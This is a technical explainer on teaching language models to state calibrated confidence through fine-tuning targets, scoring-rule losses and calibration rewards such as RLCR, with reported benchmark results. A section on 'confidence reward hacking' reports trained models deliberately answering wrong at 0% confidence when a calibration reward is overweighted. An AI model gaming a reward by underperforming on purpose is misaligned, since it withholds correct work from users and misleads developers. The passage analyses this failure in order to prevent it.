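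### Why the guarantee lapses

The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that the n test questions and the new question were equally likely to come in any order. The new question is therefore equally likely to be any of the n + 1 questions in the combined pool. The "+1" in the condition allows for the worst case, in which the new answer is wrong. Wrong answers above the cutoff therefore make up at most a share α of the pool, so the chance that the new answer is one of them is at most α.

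If users start asking different things, the new question is no longer a random member of that pool, and the argument no longer applies. Suppose the 100 tax questions in the example were the only ones in the test and made up 10% of it. At α = 15%, the product answers all 100 and gets half wrong. If tax grows to 40% of questions before the deadline, the overall error rate rises from 10% to 23%, above the promised 15%, although the model and the cutoff haven't changed. A new model version or an updated search index also breaks the condition.

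Setting a separate cutoff for each topic protects against changes in the mix of topics. On the 100 tax questions alone, α = 15% allows 14 errors. The product gave all of them the same confidence and got 50 wrong, so it would decline every tax question. The promise holds within each topic, whatever its share of the traffic, as long as the topic's questions stay similar to the graded ones. Separate cutoffs require more graded questions, particularly for strict targets. At α = 1%, a topic needs at least 99 before the product may answer anything, even if it has never made a mistake.

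## Fine-tuning a model to state its confidence

Recalibration can't help a model that states 95% confidence in nearly every answer. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so that its stated confidence varies with how likely the answer is to be right.

Fine-tuning could raise the invented product's score a lot. After recalibration, 100 of the 500 answers in its top group are still wrong, and nothing shows which. Suppose fine-tuning split this group into 300 answers with a stated confidence of 90%, of which 270 are right, and 200 with a stated confidence of 65%, of which 130 are right. With an error penalty of L = 3, the product would answer only the 300 questions at 90% and score 270 − 3 × 30 = +180, compared with +100 after recalibration alone.

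### Making the training data

Fine-tuning requires example answers that end with the right confidence level, but grading an answer shows only whether it was correct. Developers usually ask the model each training question many times and use the share of correct answers as the target confidence.

When asked the bridge question from the previous section ten times, the model answered 1932 seven times, 1930 twice and 1934 once. If 1932 is right, 70% of the answers are right. The developer takes one of the ten answers, adds "Confidence: 70%" and trains the model to give this reply to the question. After enough examples, the model should be able to answer a new question once and state a suitable confidence. The developer then needs repeated sampling only for training, not for every user's question.

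A share of 70% measured from ten samples has a margin of error of about 28 points, and with 50 samples the margin is still about 13 points. These errors are random, so they largely cancel out over thousands of training questions.

Developers can instead train on single outcomes, writing "100%" after a right answer and "0%" after a wrong one. Over the ten samples these targets also average 70%, but ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate the text of the targets, not to average their values. If the model can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, its loss is lowest when it gives "100%" a probability of 70% and "0%" a probability of 30%. A product that prints the most likely number will then print "100%", and the calibrated figure will exist only in the token probabilities, which users don't see.

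Using the share of right answers as the target has a different weakness. The target is 70% whether the model answers 1932 or 1930, so the model learns how hard the question is but not which of its answers to trust. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* proposes CalibSFT, which averages the two kinds of target.

| Target | 1932 (right, 7 samples) | 1930 or 1934 (wrong, 3 samples) | Average |
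|---|---|---|---|
| Share of right answers | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Single outcome | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Even mix | 85% | 35% | 70% |

The same paper tested all three on Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, using 5,400 of its answers to mathematics questions. On eight mathematics benchmarks, AUROC was 0.68 with single outcomes, 0.73 with shares and 0.80 with the even mix. The Brier scores, in the same order, were 0.32, 0.20 and 0.18. Giving the share more than half the weight did worse, probably because a right answer can then get a lower target than a wrong one. With a weight of 75%, for example, a right answer to a question the model gets right 10% of the time has a target of 32.5%, while a wrong answer to a question it gets right 90% of the time has a target of 67.5%.

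### Using agreement as the target

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, based the confidence targets for fine-tuning on agreement among a model's answers. They sampled ten answers per question from GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, kept the most common answer and computed the share of samples that matched it. Because models often repeat the same wrong answer, the researchers then replaced each level of agreement with the accuracy observed at that level. For example, if answers with 70% agreement were right half the time across the training set, the target would be 50%.

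This conversion greatly improved calibration. GPT-4.1-mini's ECE on new trivia questions was 0.41 before training, 0.23 after it learned to state raw agreement, and 0.08 after it was trained on converted targets. Discrimination was about the same with either kind of target. Training also raised AUROC from 0.75 to 0.83, without a measurable change in accuracy.

The conversion also helps when a product always shows the model's most likely answer. The share of right answers among the samples is the accuracy of an answer picked from them at random. The most likely answer may be right more often, as it is for the bridge, and the converted targets describe the accuracy of that answer.

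Steyvers and colleagues also added a little random noise to the targets. The noise didn't measurably change calibration or discrimination, but on trivia the model used 81 different confidence values instead of 12. A finer scale makes it easier to set a precise threshold.

### The data must include wrong answers

Training a model only on questions it answers correctly, so that it doesn't learn to repeat mistakes, can teach it to state high confidence every time. In an experiment in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. It got 963 right every time, 729 wrong every time, and 308 in between. The first training set kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right. Nearly all of these had a target confidence of 95%, so the model learned to write 95%, and its AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51.

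Training on all 2,000 questions raised AUROC to 0.77. Training with the targets shuffled among the questions left AUROC at chance, so the improvement came from the targets and not from practice with the format. But the model learned to state almost no confidence levels except 5% and 95%. Its answers at 95% were right 77% of the time, and those at 5% were right 22% of the time. Recalibration can easily correct both confidence levels.

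CalibSFT deals with this lopsidedness by drawing the same number of training examples for every target value. This reduced the share of the model's answers at the extremes of the scale from 76% to 14%. ECE improved from 0.16 to 0.14, but AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.80, so balancing is mainly useful when developers need a wide range of values, for instance as a starting point for reinforcement learning.

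A team can keep wrong answers in the data without teaching the model to give them. CalibSFT trains the model on the confidence text in every example, but on the reasoning and answer text only when the answer is right.

### Three earlier steps

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) showed a model stating calibrated confidence in its own answers, which to their knowledge no one had done before. They trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 arithmetic questions, and the target for each was the model's accuracy on questions of the same type. This takes less compute than sampling every question, but it gives poor targets for unusual cases. They give the example of "10 × 10 = 100", which could get a low target because GPT-3 did badly on most two-digit multiplication.

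They compared these written numbers with a model trained on whether each individual answer was correct, using the probability it gave to "True" as its confidence, as P(True) does. The written numbers did better on questions with several valid answers, with a Brier score of 0.22 against 0.34, but worse on multiplication and division, with 0.16 against 0.12.

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2024) trained models to admit ignorance instead of stating a number. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes the method as finding the training questions that the model gets wrong, then training it to answer them with a refusal such as "I don't know". Zhang and colleagues found that the habit of refusing carried over to other tasks. The drawback is that the model learns a fixed rule for when to refuse. If the penalty for a wrong answer changes, the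 developer may have to retrain the model, whereas a model that states its confidence needs only a new threshold.

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, trained models to estimate uncertainty from a small set of answers graded as right or wrong. A thousand examples were enough to beat the baseline methods. They used LoRA, which makes fine-tuning a large model practical by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. They also found that many models could estimate the uncertainty of other models' answers.

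### ConfTuner

ConfTuner, which Li and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, trains the model with a scoring rule instead of imitation and needs only one graded answer per question.

The model first writes its answer, followed by "Confidence:". At that point it has a probability for every token that could come next. ConfTuner keeps only the tokens that stand for confidence levels, such as 0 to 100, and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. If qᵢ is the resulting probability of level i, N is the highest level, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

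tokenized Brier loss = Σ qᵢ (y − i/N)².

The loss is the Brier score the model would get on average if it sampled its stated confidence from its own probabilities. Suppose it gives "95" a probability of 80% and "60" a probability of 20%. If the answer is wrong, the loss is 0.8 × 0.9025 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.79. If the answer is right, the loss is 0.8 × 0.0025 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.03. After a wrong answer, training moves probability from "95" to "60" and other low numbers. After a right answer, it moves probability the other way.

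Over many questions, the loss is lowest when the model states the confidence level closest to its true chance of being right. Let η be that chance. As with the ordinary Brier score, stating level i instead of η raises the expected penalty by (i/N − η)², which is smallest for the level closest to η. The expected loss averages these penalties, weighted by the probability the model gives each level, so the model minimizes it by putting all its probability on the closest level. Li and colleagues prove that the loss is a proper scoring rule in this sense. If η is 70%, the expected penalty is 0.0625 higher for "95" than for "70", so the model does best to write "70" every time. Training it to imitate the same outcomes would have made it write "100" most of the time.

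Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Ministral 8B were trained on HotpotQA, whose questions often need several steps of reasoning. They were then tested on new HotpotQA questions and four other datasets, which cover trivia, school mathematics, implicit reasoning and common misconceptions. Two of the baselines, SaySelf and LACIE, also involve training. SaySelf uses agreement among sampled answers as its target, and LACIE uses pairs of confident and unconfident answers labelled by another model. The table shows averages over the five datasets.

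| Model | ECE untrained | ECE LACIE | ECE SaySelf | ECE ConfTuner | AUROC untrained | AUROC ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Qwen | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Ministral | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

ConfTuner also needed far less data and computing time than the other trained methods. It used 2,000 graded answers and took four minutes on four graphics processors, while SaySelf took two hours and needed 100 samples for each of 90,000 questions.

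The ECE figures are weaker evidence for fine-tuning than they seem. None of the baselines recalibrates the untrained model's confidence numbers, which would also have lowered ECE and taken very little compute. The rise in AUROC is better evidence, because simple recalibration can't produce it. But the resulting AUROC, just below 0.7, is only about as good as the invented product's 0.71.

Where in the reply the model states its confidence also matters. When the fine-tuned Llama had to state its confidence before its answer, average ECE rose from 0.11 to 0.18 and AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.64.

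A probe may do nearly as well as fine-tuning. Li and colleagues compared ConfTuner with a probe, a linear classifier that read Llama's internal state and left the model unchanged. The probe's average AUROC was 0.66, with an ECE of 0.13. ConfTuner's AUROC was less than 0.02 higher, although Kapoor and colleagues had found it necessary to train the model's own features. A team that runs an open-weight model should try a probe first, since it can't damage the model's answers.

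### Confidence for a closed model's answers

A team that can't fine-tune its main model can train a small one to judge the main model's answers. Li and colleagues trained Llama to state confidence in answers from GPT-4o, whose weights are closed. Over the five sets, Llama's stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.10 and an average AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.16 and 0.59 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence.

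Most of that rise in AUROC came from one set of yes-or-no style reasoning questions, where it went from 0.52 to 0.65. On each of the other four question sets, including trivia, it rose by less than 0.02. For a factual product built on GPT-4o, recalibrating the model's own stated confidence might have worked about as well at a lower cost. A second model makes more sense when the main model states the same confidence every time.

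### A direct loss or reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can use the same scoring rule by giving a higher reward for a lower Brier penalty. If the developer already knows whether the answer is right, this is a roundabout way to train the stated confidence, because the developer can also calculate the penalty for every confidence the model could state.

In the example above, the direct loss uses the penalties for "95" and "60" at once, while reinforcement learning has to sample numbers and compare their rewards. If it samples eight numbers for the same wrong answer, all eight will be "95" about 17% of the time, and comparing them then gives no indication of what would have been better. If the model gives "95" a probability of 99%, this happens 92% of the time. On average, both methods push the model in the same direction, but sampling adds noise. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes,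 Schmith and colleagues (2026) chose a direct loss for a model that routes court communications because it reaches the same optimum as reinforcement learning without the variance.

Both methods are slow to teach a model to use numbers it almost never writes, because the gradient on a confidence level is proportional to the probability the model already gives it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* proves this for reinforcement learning, and the same algebra applies to the tokenized Brier loss. If "30" has a probability of 0.1%, the gradient towards it is at most 0.001, compared with 0.999 when the model is trained to imitate a written target of "30". This is a practical problem because the three open models in that paper stated less than 50% confidence in under 5% of their answers. It may be one reason why ConfTuner improved Qwen so little.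 A short round of training on sampled targets can get the model to use low numbers before it is trained with a scoring rule.

Generating the training targets can take more compute than the training. For CalibSFT, generating 50 answers to each of about 37,000 questions took 147 GPU-hours, while fine-tuning took 9. Generating ten answers per question instead reduced the sampling time to 32 GPU-hours. A full run of reinforcement learning, by comparison, took 127 GPU-hours.

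Reinforcement learning is worthwhile when the team wants to change the model's answers or reasoning as well as its stated confidence. A direct loss on the confidence tokens treats the preceding text as fixed, so it can't reward the model for checking its work.

### Targets that go out of date

A target estimated from samples reflects the accuracy of the model that produced them. If a later version answers the bridge question correctly every time but still writes 70%, it has become underconfident. Lin and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested GPT-3 on easier questions than those it had trained on. Its median accuracy was 21% on the old question types and 65% on the new ones, where its stated confidence was too low.

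Fine-tuning can create the same problem by itself. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B was about 94% accurate and had an ECE of 0.03. After CalibSFT, its accuracy was the same but its ECE was 0.31. With accuracy that high, nearly all of this calibration error must be underconfidence. The balanced training set is a likely cause, since it made low confidence far more common than it was in the model's real results on easy questions.

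Teams should draw new samples whenever the model changes, and do the confidence training after any training meant to improve the answers. Resampling answers to a few hundred questions takes little compute and can show whether the old targets still hold.

### Weak transfer to new topics

Fine-tuning a model to state its confidence works best on the topics in the training data. Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini on trivia, mathematics and academic questions together, then tested it on three new question sets. ECE fell from 0.33 to 0.20 on legal questions and from 0.23 to 0.18 on medical ones, but rose from 0.10 to 0.18 on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. AUROC improved by 0.04 to 0.06 on all three.

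Calibration improved when the model also learned to pick which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly, with ECE of 0.15, 0.15 and 0.13 on the three new sets. Training on the comparisons alone didn't improve the calibration of its stated confidence.

Training on a narrower set of questions can do harm that ECE does not show. CalibSFT trained Qwen3-8B only on mathematics, and the model's ECE on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, fell from 0.37 to 0.15. But its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, so its stated confidence was closer to its average accuracy but worse at picking out wrong answers. The training topic also mattered for ConfTuner, where Llama's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.04 after training on HotpotQA and 0.23 after training on mathematics.

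A factual product should train on its own users' questions, and the test should include topics that were absent from training.

### Damage to the answers

Training a model to state its confidence can make its answers less accurate. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy on trivia fell from 57% to 50% in the experiment that raised its AUROC to 0.77. ConfTuner lowered accuracy in 12 of 15 combinations of model and question set, mostly by three points or less, though Ministral lost almost six points on one set.

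*Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) warns that training on wrong answers may improve a model's stated confidence but lower its accuracy. Leaving the answer text out of training altogether can be much worse. When CalibSFT trained only the confidence tokens, accuracy on the mathematics sets fell from 59% to 44%, because the loss had no term to preserve the model's reasoning. Accuracy stayed at 59% when CalibSFT also trained on the text of right answers. ConfTuner adds a similar loss term for Llama. Without it, the model sometimes left out its confidence or repeated itself.

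These experiments measured accuracy on question sets. A deployed assistant also has to follow instructions, use tools and hold a conversation, so the team should retest those abilities after fine-tuning. The team can also avoid the risk of weakening them by letting the original model write the answer and using the fine-tuned copy only to state the confidence. With LoRA, both models can share one set of base weights, and the software turns on the additional weights once the answer is complete.

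## Reinforcement learning with a calibration reward

Most reasoning models are trained with correctness-only reinforcement learning (often called RLVR), which gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward is the same whatever confidence the model states, so it doesn't encourage accurate confidence. Developers can add a term to the reward that depends on the stated confidence. Training then shapes the reasoning, the answer and the confidence together, but a badly chosen term can train the model to give wrong answers even when it could give right ones.

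### Correctness minus the squared confidence error

The best-known reward of this kind is RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which Damani and colleagues presented at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026. It subtracts the squared confidence error from the correctness reward:

reward = y − (c − y)²,

where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer therefore earns 2c − c², and a wrong one earns −c². At 90% confidence these come to 0.99 and −0.81. At 0% both are zero.

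If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p(2c − c²) − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)².

The last term is zero when c = p, so the model gets the highest expected reward, p², by stating its true chance of being right. If p is 30%, stating 30% gives an expected reward of 0.09, while stating 90% gives 0.09 − 0.36 = −0.27. The reward also favors accuracy, because p² rises with p. When the stated confidence matches the true chance, an answer that is 60% likely to be right gives 0.36, and one that is 40% likely gives 0.16.

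The reward also favours better discrimination. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on a group of answers, and 80% of them are right. Its average reward is 0.64. If it learns to state 90% on the 60% of these answers that are right 90% of the time, and 65% on the other 40%, which are right 65% of the time, the average rises to 0.655, although the answers are the same.

The average RLCR reward over a test equals accuracy minus the Brier score. The invented product's average reward would be 0.64 − 0.235 = 0.405 with its raw confidence and 0.446 after recalibration.

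### Results on factual questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question came with eight paragraphs of text. For two thirds of the questions, the researchers had removed one or both of the paragraphs that held the answer, so that the model would often have good reason for doubt. The model wrote 32 replies to each question, each with its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence score. The training algorithm, GRPO, then made replies with a higher reward than the average for that question more likely and the others less likely.

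The table compares results on ordinary HotpotQA questions and on six unfamiliar sets. The classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model that judges answers from the model trained only for correctness.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar ECE | Unfamiliar AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
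| Correctness-only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness-only, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The fall in HotpotQA ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 is less impressive than it looks. After correctness-only training, the model stated almost 100% confidence on every answer, so its ECE equals its error rate of 37%. Stating 63% on every answer would have brought the ECE close to zero and the Brier score to 0.23, not far from RLCR's 0.21. The rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69 matters more because replacing one constant confidence with another could not produce it. The classifier achieved most of that rise on familiar questions but did much worse than RLCR on unfamiliar ones.

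RLCR's average on the unfamiliar datasets obscures both overconfidence and underconfidence. It did well on TriviaQA, with an ECE of 0.06 and an AUROC of 0.73. On SimpleQA, the model was right 12% of the time and had an ECE of 0.34, so its confidence averaged about 46% if it was overconfident throughout. On CommonsenseQA, it was right 91% of the time and had an ECE of 0.30, nearly all of which must be underconfidence. Correctness-only training scored better there, with an ECE of 0.09, but only because it makes the model nearly certain of most answers and the test was easy. The RLCR model seems to default to middling confidence on unfamiliar questions.

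In one of the paper's examples, the question is who won an oceanography award in 2018. The model trained only for correctness invented a winner and stated 100% confidence. The model trained with RLCR also invented a winner, but wrote that the name was not well known in the field and stated 25% confidence. RLCR didn't give the model the missing fact, but a product that hides low-confidence answers would have withheld the second answer and shown the first.

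The written analysis helps, but the reward accounts for most of the improvement in calibration. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained with the calibration reward to skip the analysis, its replies shrank from 249 tokens to 113 and its HotpotQA ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model trained only for correctness to write a similar analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. A team that pays by the token could therefore leave out the analysis and recalibrate.

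The RLCR paper also describes a calibration check that doesn't require grading the model's answers. If a question has only one right answer, the model's average confidences in the different answers it gives shouldn't add up to more than 100%. After RLCR, the sums stayed close to 100% on HotpotQA but went above it on unfamiliar questions. Any team that uses verbalized confidence can run this check on live questions.

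### Results in mathematics

In a second experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the same model on 15,000 mathematics problems. On three mathematics tests, RLCR averaged 72.7% accuracy with an ECE of 0.10, compared with 72.9% and 0.26 for correctness-only training. The separate classifier matched RLCR's ECE and was better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67.

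The model's analyses in this experiment were vague, so the researchers tried fine-tuning it first on 500 detailed ones written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. This raised RLCR's AUROC to 0.78, but accuracy on unfamiliar questions fell from 51% to 44%. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then gave an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a line to the prompt that warned it not to give arbitrary numbers as final answers brought accuracy back to 50%. A team that trains on one type of question should read some of the model's replies to other types, because accuracy alone wouldn't have shown how easy this problem was to fix.

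### Rewarding only the confidence

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025), also presented at ICLR 2026, used the log score. The model first answers the question, then states its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. Training treats the answer as fixed and rewards only the confidence. The method keeps confidence values slightly away from 0% and 100% to avoid infinite penalties.

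On TriviaQA, this training lowered the ECE of Llama 3 8B from 0.35 to 0.02 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while its accuracy stayed at 63%. A probe reached the same ECE with an AUROC of 0.82. Agreement among repeated answers also had an AUROC of 0.82. For three other models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, ECE after training was between 0.09 and 0.15.

The training carried over to new topics better than the probe did. On medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11, compared with 0.21 for the probe. On CommonsenseQA, ECE stayed at about 0.29, though AUROC improved from 0.54 to 0.64. The probe's ECE rose to 0.48.

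Each training run took seven days on one graphics processor. When the answer is fixed, a direct loss such as ConfTuner's could train for the same goal without sampling noise. The model learns its chance of passing the grader, which in this case accepted any answer that shared enough words with the reference. With the faulty grader described earlier, the model would learn to state 48% confidence on answers that are right 30% of the time. The team should check the grader before training starts.

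### Averaging over all answer thresholds

A third approach starts from the answer threshold t. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first tried stating a random threshold in each training question and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. This failed because the model's refusal rate hardly responded to the threshold, and the model refused too often even at a threshold of zero. Moon's experiments had shown that models without such training also hardly respond to thresholds.

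They then had the model state a confidence c and applied the threshold outside the model, so that an answer counts as given only if c is at least t. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and abstention 2t − 1. Answering is still worthwhile only above the threshold, because an answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average. The reward for a reply is its average over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The reply counts as an answer for thresholds up to c and as an abstention for the rest, and those abstentions contribute

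∫ from c to 1 of (2t − 1) dt = c − c².

The reward is therefore c + c − c² = 2c − c² for a right answer and −c + c − c² = −c² for a wrong one, the same as in RLCR.

RLCR gives every threshold the same weight, which suits a product whose threshold hasn't been chosen yet. A team that already knows its threshold could give more weight to thresholds near it, since a confidence error changes what the product does only when it puts an answer on the wrong side of the threshold. Wu and colleagues tried one unequal weighting, which emphasizes thresholds near 0 and 1 and turns the reward into a form of the log score. On very hard mathematics problems, it gave an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.90 for equal weights.

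Those results came from a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 trained on mathematics. With correctness-only training, the same model had an AUROC of 0.79 and slightly lower accuracy, at 36% against 40%. GPT-5 was right far more often, but its AUROC was 0.71.

The training transferred less well to factual questions. On SimpleQA, the small model was right 6% of the time, and training reduced its calibration error, measured with a smoothed version of ECE, from 0.82 to 0.46. Wu and colleagues call this comparable to frontier models, but while Gemini 2.5 Pro's error was 0.45, GPT-5's was 0.10. Training also raised the small model's AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70, so recalibration could make its confidence useful, but the raw numbers are too inaccurate to show to users.

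Some training algorithms produce another confidence signal as a by-product. PPO, which Wu and colleagues used, trains a second network to predict the reward. When the reward is for correctness, this prediction estimates the chance that the answer is right. Its error was 0.06 on the hard mathematics problems, the lowest of any method they tried, but 0.67 on SimpleQA, worse than the trained model's stated confidence.

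### When a wrong answer pays

A team that wants better calibration might simply give the confidence term more weight. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show why this is dangerous. If the squared error counts k times, an honest model expects to earn

p − kp(1 − p).

With k = 2 and p = 30%, the expected reward is 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns 0, because the model correctly predicted it would be wrong. The model therefore earns more by deliberately answering wrong whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. This is called confidence reward hacking.

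The table shows several rewards for the invented product's three groups, assuming that the model states its confidence honestly. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence always receives a reward of 0, so wherever the table shows a negative figure, the model gets a higher reward by answering wrong on purpose.

| Reward | Right 80% of the time | Right 60% | Right 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
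| RLCR | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 0.48 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| Correctness plus log score | 0.30 | −0.07 | −0.31 |
| Squared error alone | −0.16 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Log score alone | −0.50 | −0.67 | −0.61 |

Doubling the squared error would make the product lose the 60 right answers in its lowest group, and accuracy would fall from 64% to 58%. Adding the log score at full weight would make it lose the right answers in the middle group as well, and accuracy would fall to 40%. With either scoring rule alone as the reward, the product would answer nothing correctly.

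Tan and colleagues derive a general test for such rewards. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer at confidence c and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. If honesty is the best policy, the model expects to earn

V(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p).

When the probability p of a right answer rises slightly, the model's best expected reward V changes at the rate f(p) − g(p), the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong one at confidence p. The accompanying change in stated confidence c doesn't affect this rate, because c is already at its best value. So the model gains from being more accurate as long as a right answer earns more than a wrong one at the same confidence. In any sensible reward, f rises with confidence and g falls, so a developer only has to compare them at the lowest confidence the model can state. In RLCR both are 0 there, which is just enough to reward accuracy at every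 higher confidence. If the squared error is doubled, a right answer at 0% earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the model loses reward by becoming more accurate when its confidence is low.

### Collapse and selective failure

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B on four sets of questions to see whether models exploit these rewards. When the reward was only the squared error or only the log score, accuracy fell below 0.1% on all four sets. The next table gives accuracy on a version of HotpotQA in which the researchers removed two sources at random from each question, making some questions much harder than others.

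| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness plus 0.19 × log score | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

Doubling the squared error in the reward reduced the model's right answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the arithmetic predicts. In some replies the model wrote "Unknown" and stated 0% confidence.

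A reward that favors some deliberately wrong answers doesn't always do harm, because training may not lead the model to give them. Doubling the squared-error term lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point at every difficulty on one of the two mathematics sets, but on the other, accuracy collapsed completely. Damani and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they added the log score to correctness. In an artificial guessing game, the model learned to give an invalid answer at 0% confidence nearly every time. On HotpotQA, accuracy was 59.5%, slightly below the 62.1% with RLCR.

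Developers can't detect this failure from calibration scores. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the squared error alone, it ended with an ECE of 0, a Brier score of 0 and no right answers. Developers should therefore track accuracy during training, separately for easy and hard questions, and count the replies that state almost no confidence.

### Making the log score safe

The log score fails the test because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches zero. Tan and colleagues propose clipping, which means treating any confidence below a small value ε as ε, and any above 1 − ε as 1 − ε. The log score's weight k must also be small enough that a right answer at confidence ε still earns at least as much as a wrong one:

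k ≤ 1/ln((1 − ε)/ε).

With ε = 1/203, or about 0.5%, the largest safe weight is 1/ln 202 = 0.19, the value in the last row of the table. Accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training on all four sets. Clipping without a lower weight would be of little use, because at k = 1 the inequality requires ε to be at least 27%, which would effectively limit the model to confidences between 27% and 73%.

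*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended RLCR so that a model lists three candidate answers, each with its own confidence. The reward adds up the right answers but averages the squared errors in confidence, so a right answer given 0% confidence still earns two thirds of a point more than a wrong answer given 0%. On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, the lists contained 0.27 right answers on average, compared with 0.22 for three separate replies from a model trained with ordinary RLCR, and used about a third of the tokens. In medical diagnosis, however, the first answer on the list was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the ordinary RLCR model. The method therefore suits products that show users several possibilities better than products that must give a single answer.

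### Rewards that lean towards over- or underconfidence

RLCR penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence equally. If a model's true chance of being right is 70%, stating either 90% or 50% lowers its expected reward by 0.04. Tan and colleagues also built rewards that pass their test but penalize one direction more. The most cautious one gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. Stating the true chance still gives the highest expected reward, but when that chance is 70%, stating 90% lowers the expected reward by 0.13 and stating 50% lowers it by 0.05. Another reward penalizes underconfidence more. It reduces the expected reward by 0.018 for stating 90% and 0.024 for stating 50%.

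These differences matter because training never reaches the exact optimum, and the remaining errors tend to be in the direction that the reward penalizes less. Across three small models and several sets of questions, confidence generally moved in the expected direction, and training on correctness alone produced the most overconfident models. The one clear exception was a model that often failed to follow the required format.

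On one mathematics set, the cautious reward lowered accuracy on easy problems to 33%, from 53% with correctness-only training, even though in theory the model gained nothing by answering wrongly. Removing the incentive to answer wrongly therefore doesn't guarantee that training will go well. Most teams have little reason to use a lopsided reward, since recalibration can raise or lower a model's confidence after training with almost no extra work.

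### Separating reasoning from confidence

Even with a safe reward, training a model for both accuracy and calibration could make it worse at one of them. This concern motivates *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma et al., ICML 2026), which Tan and colleagues cite for the point that training for calibration may reduce accuracy.

One way this could happen is through GRPO's comparison of each reply with the average of its group. Suppose most of the replies to a question are right and state 95% confidence, which earns almost 1 under RLCR. A reply that is also right but states 40% confidence earns 0.64, which is below the group's average. Training then makes that whole reply less likely, including its sound reasoning and right answer. RLCR also rewards improvements in accuracy on hard questions less than correctness-only training does. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20%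 adds 0.03 to the expected reward under RLCR, compared with 0.10 under correctness-only training.

According to Tan and colleagues, the method of Ma and colleagues rewards a model for stating a confidence close to a smoothed measure of its accuracy, based on the absolute difference between the two. Tan's group objects that this is not a proper scoring rule. That would be a serious flaw if confidence were compared with single outcomes, because the absolute difference would push it toward 0% or 100%. Smoothing weakens the objection. If the smoothed measure were exactly 70% for a model that is right 70% of the time, the model would earn the most reward by reporting 70%. The method therefore depends on how closely the smoothed measure follows the true chance of being right.

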